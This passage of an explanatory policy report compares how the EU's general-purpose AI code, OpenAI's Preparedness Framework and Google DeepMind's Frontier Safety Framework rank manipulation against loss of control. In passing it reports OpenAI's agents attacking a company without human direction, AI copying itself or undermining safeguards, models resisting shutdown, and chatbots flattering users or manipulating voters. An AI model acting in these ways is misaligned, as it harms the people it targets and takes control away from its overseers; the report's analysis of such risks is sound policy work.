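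The table's categories do not match manipulation and loss of control, so it does not rank one against the other. Misinformation includes falsehoods that people spread without AI. The "adverse outcomes" category covers any harm from advances in AI, including lost jobs. The severity ratings also leave out how likely each risk is. The survey closed in September 2025, ten months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it may understate how worried the same people would be now. The report's chapter on AI calls loss of control the "ultimate threat" to societies, but gives more space to unemployment and military accidents.

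The European Union does not rank the two. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act, names four risks:

- helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, when humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or important decision-makers

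Developers must always assess all four risks, according to CSET, Lohn's research centre at Georgetown. They must also look for other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The code lists six features that can make a risk more serious, including irreversibility, speed and the number of people a model reaches, but it does not say how to weigh them against one another. For example, a chatbot with a billion users could score highly on reach, while a rogue agent could score highly on irreversibility.

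The *Code of Practice for GPAI* does not list being easily fooled among its four risks, but it treats unreliable performance and safeguards that attackers can easily remove as possible sources of risk. This fits the view that weak AI is dangerous because of what it may lead to, but it leaves out accidents like those of the sepsis tool. The code covers only risks specific to the most capable models, so it excludes a narrow medical program however many patients the program harms.

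The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks by how they arise, and such lists can quickly go out of date. According to a summary of the report on the legal blog Inside Privacy, criminals were already using AI for cyberattacks, but AI systems were not yet carrying out attacks entirely by themselves. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked a company without human direction.

AI companies have moved in different directions on manipulation. OpenAI's first safety framework, introduced in late 2023, tracked four kinds of dangerous ability, including persuasion and a model's ability to act on its own (OpenAI). Its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three, not including persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The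 revision also put several abilities that could help an AI escape control, such as copying itself and undermining safeguards, in a lower category for risks that need more research, so it did not simply replace persuasion with loss of control.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five tests that an ability must pass before OpenAI will track it. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that persuasion failed the last test. He sees some sense in excluding harms that people can repair after they appear, but objects that mass persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo once it had begun. Fortune (2025) reports that other critics also singled out the removal of persuasion from the framework.

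The later experiments on political chatbots give each side some support. More than half of a chatbot's effect on people's opinions disappeared within a month, so the damage to any one voter may be largely temporary. But if the effect changes the result of an election, that result stands even after voters return to their earlier views.

In September, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. It set a "critical capability level", a threshold for models whose powers of manipulation could be misused to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. The company said it wanted to use evidence to stay ahead of emerging risks, and a representative told Axios that it had developed new tests for this ability (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*,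 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later described the threshold as "exploratory" when it announced the manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. The company had decided that the ability was worth measuring, but had not concluded that manipulation was the greater danger.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation under "misuse", with weapons and hacking, and treats misalignment separately. That division fits a propagandist who directs a chatbot at voters better than it fits a chatbot that learns to flatter users because they reward it with approval, since in the second case nobody is misusing the model. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which dates the new version to 17 April 2026, calls it an improvement but notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Google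 could therefore drop manipulation from its list as easily as OpenAI did.
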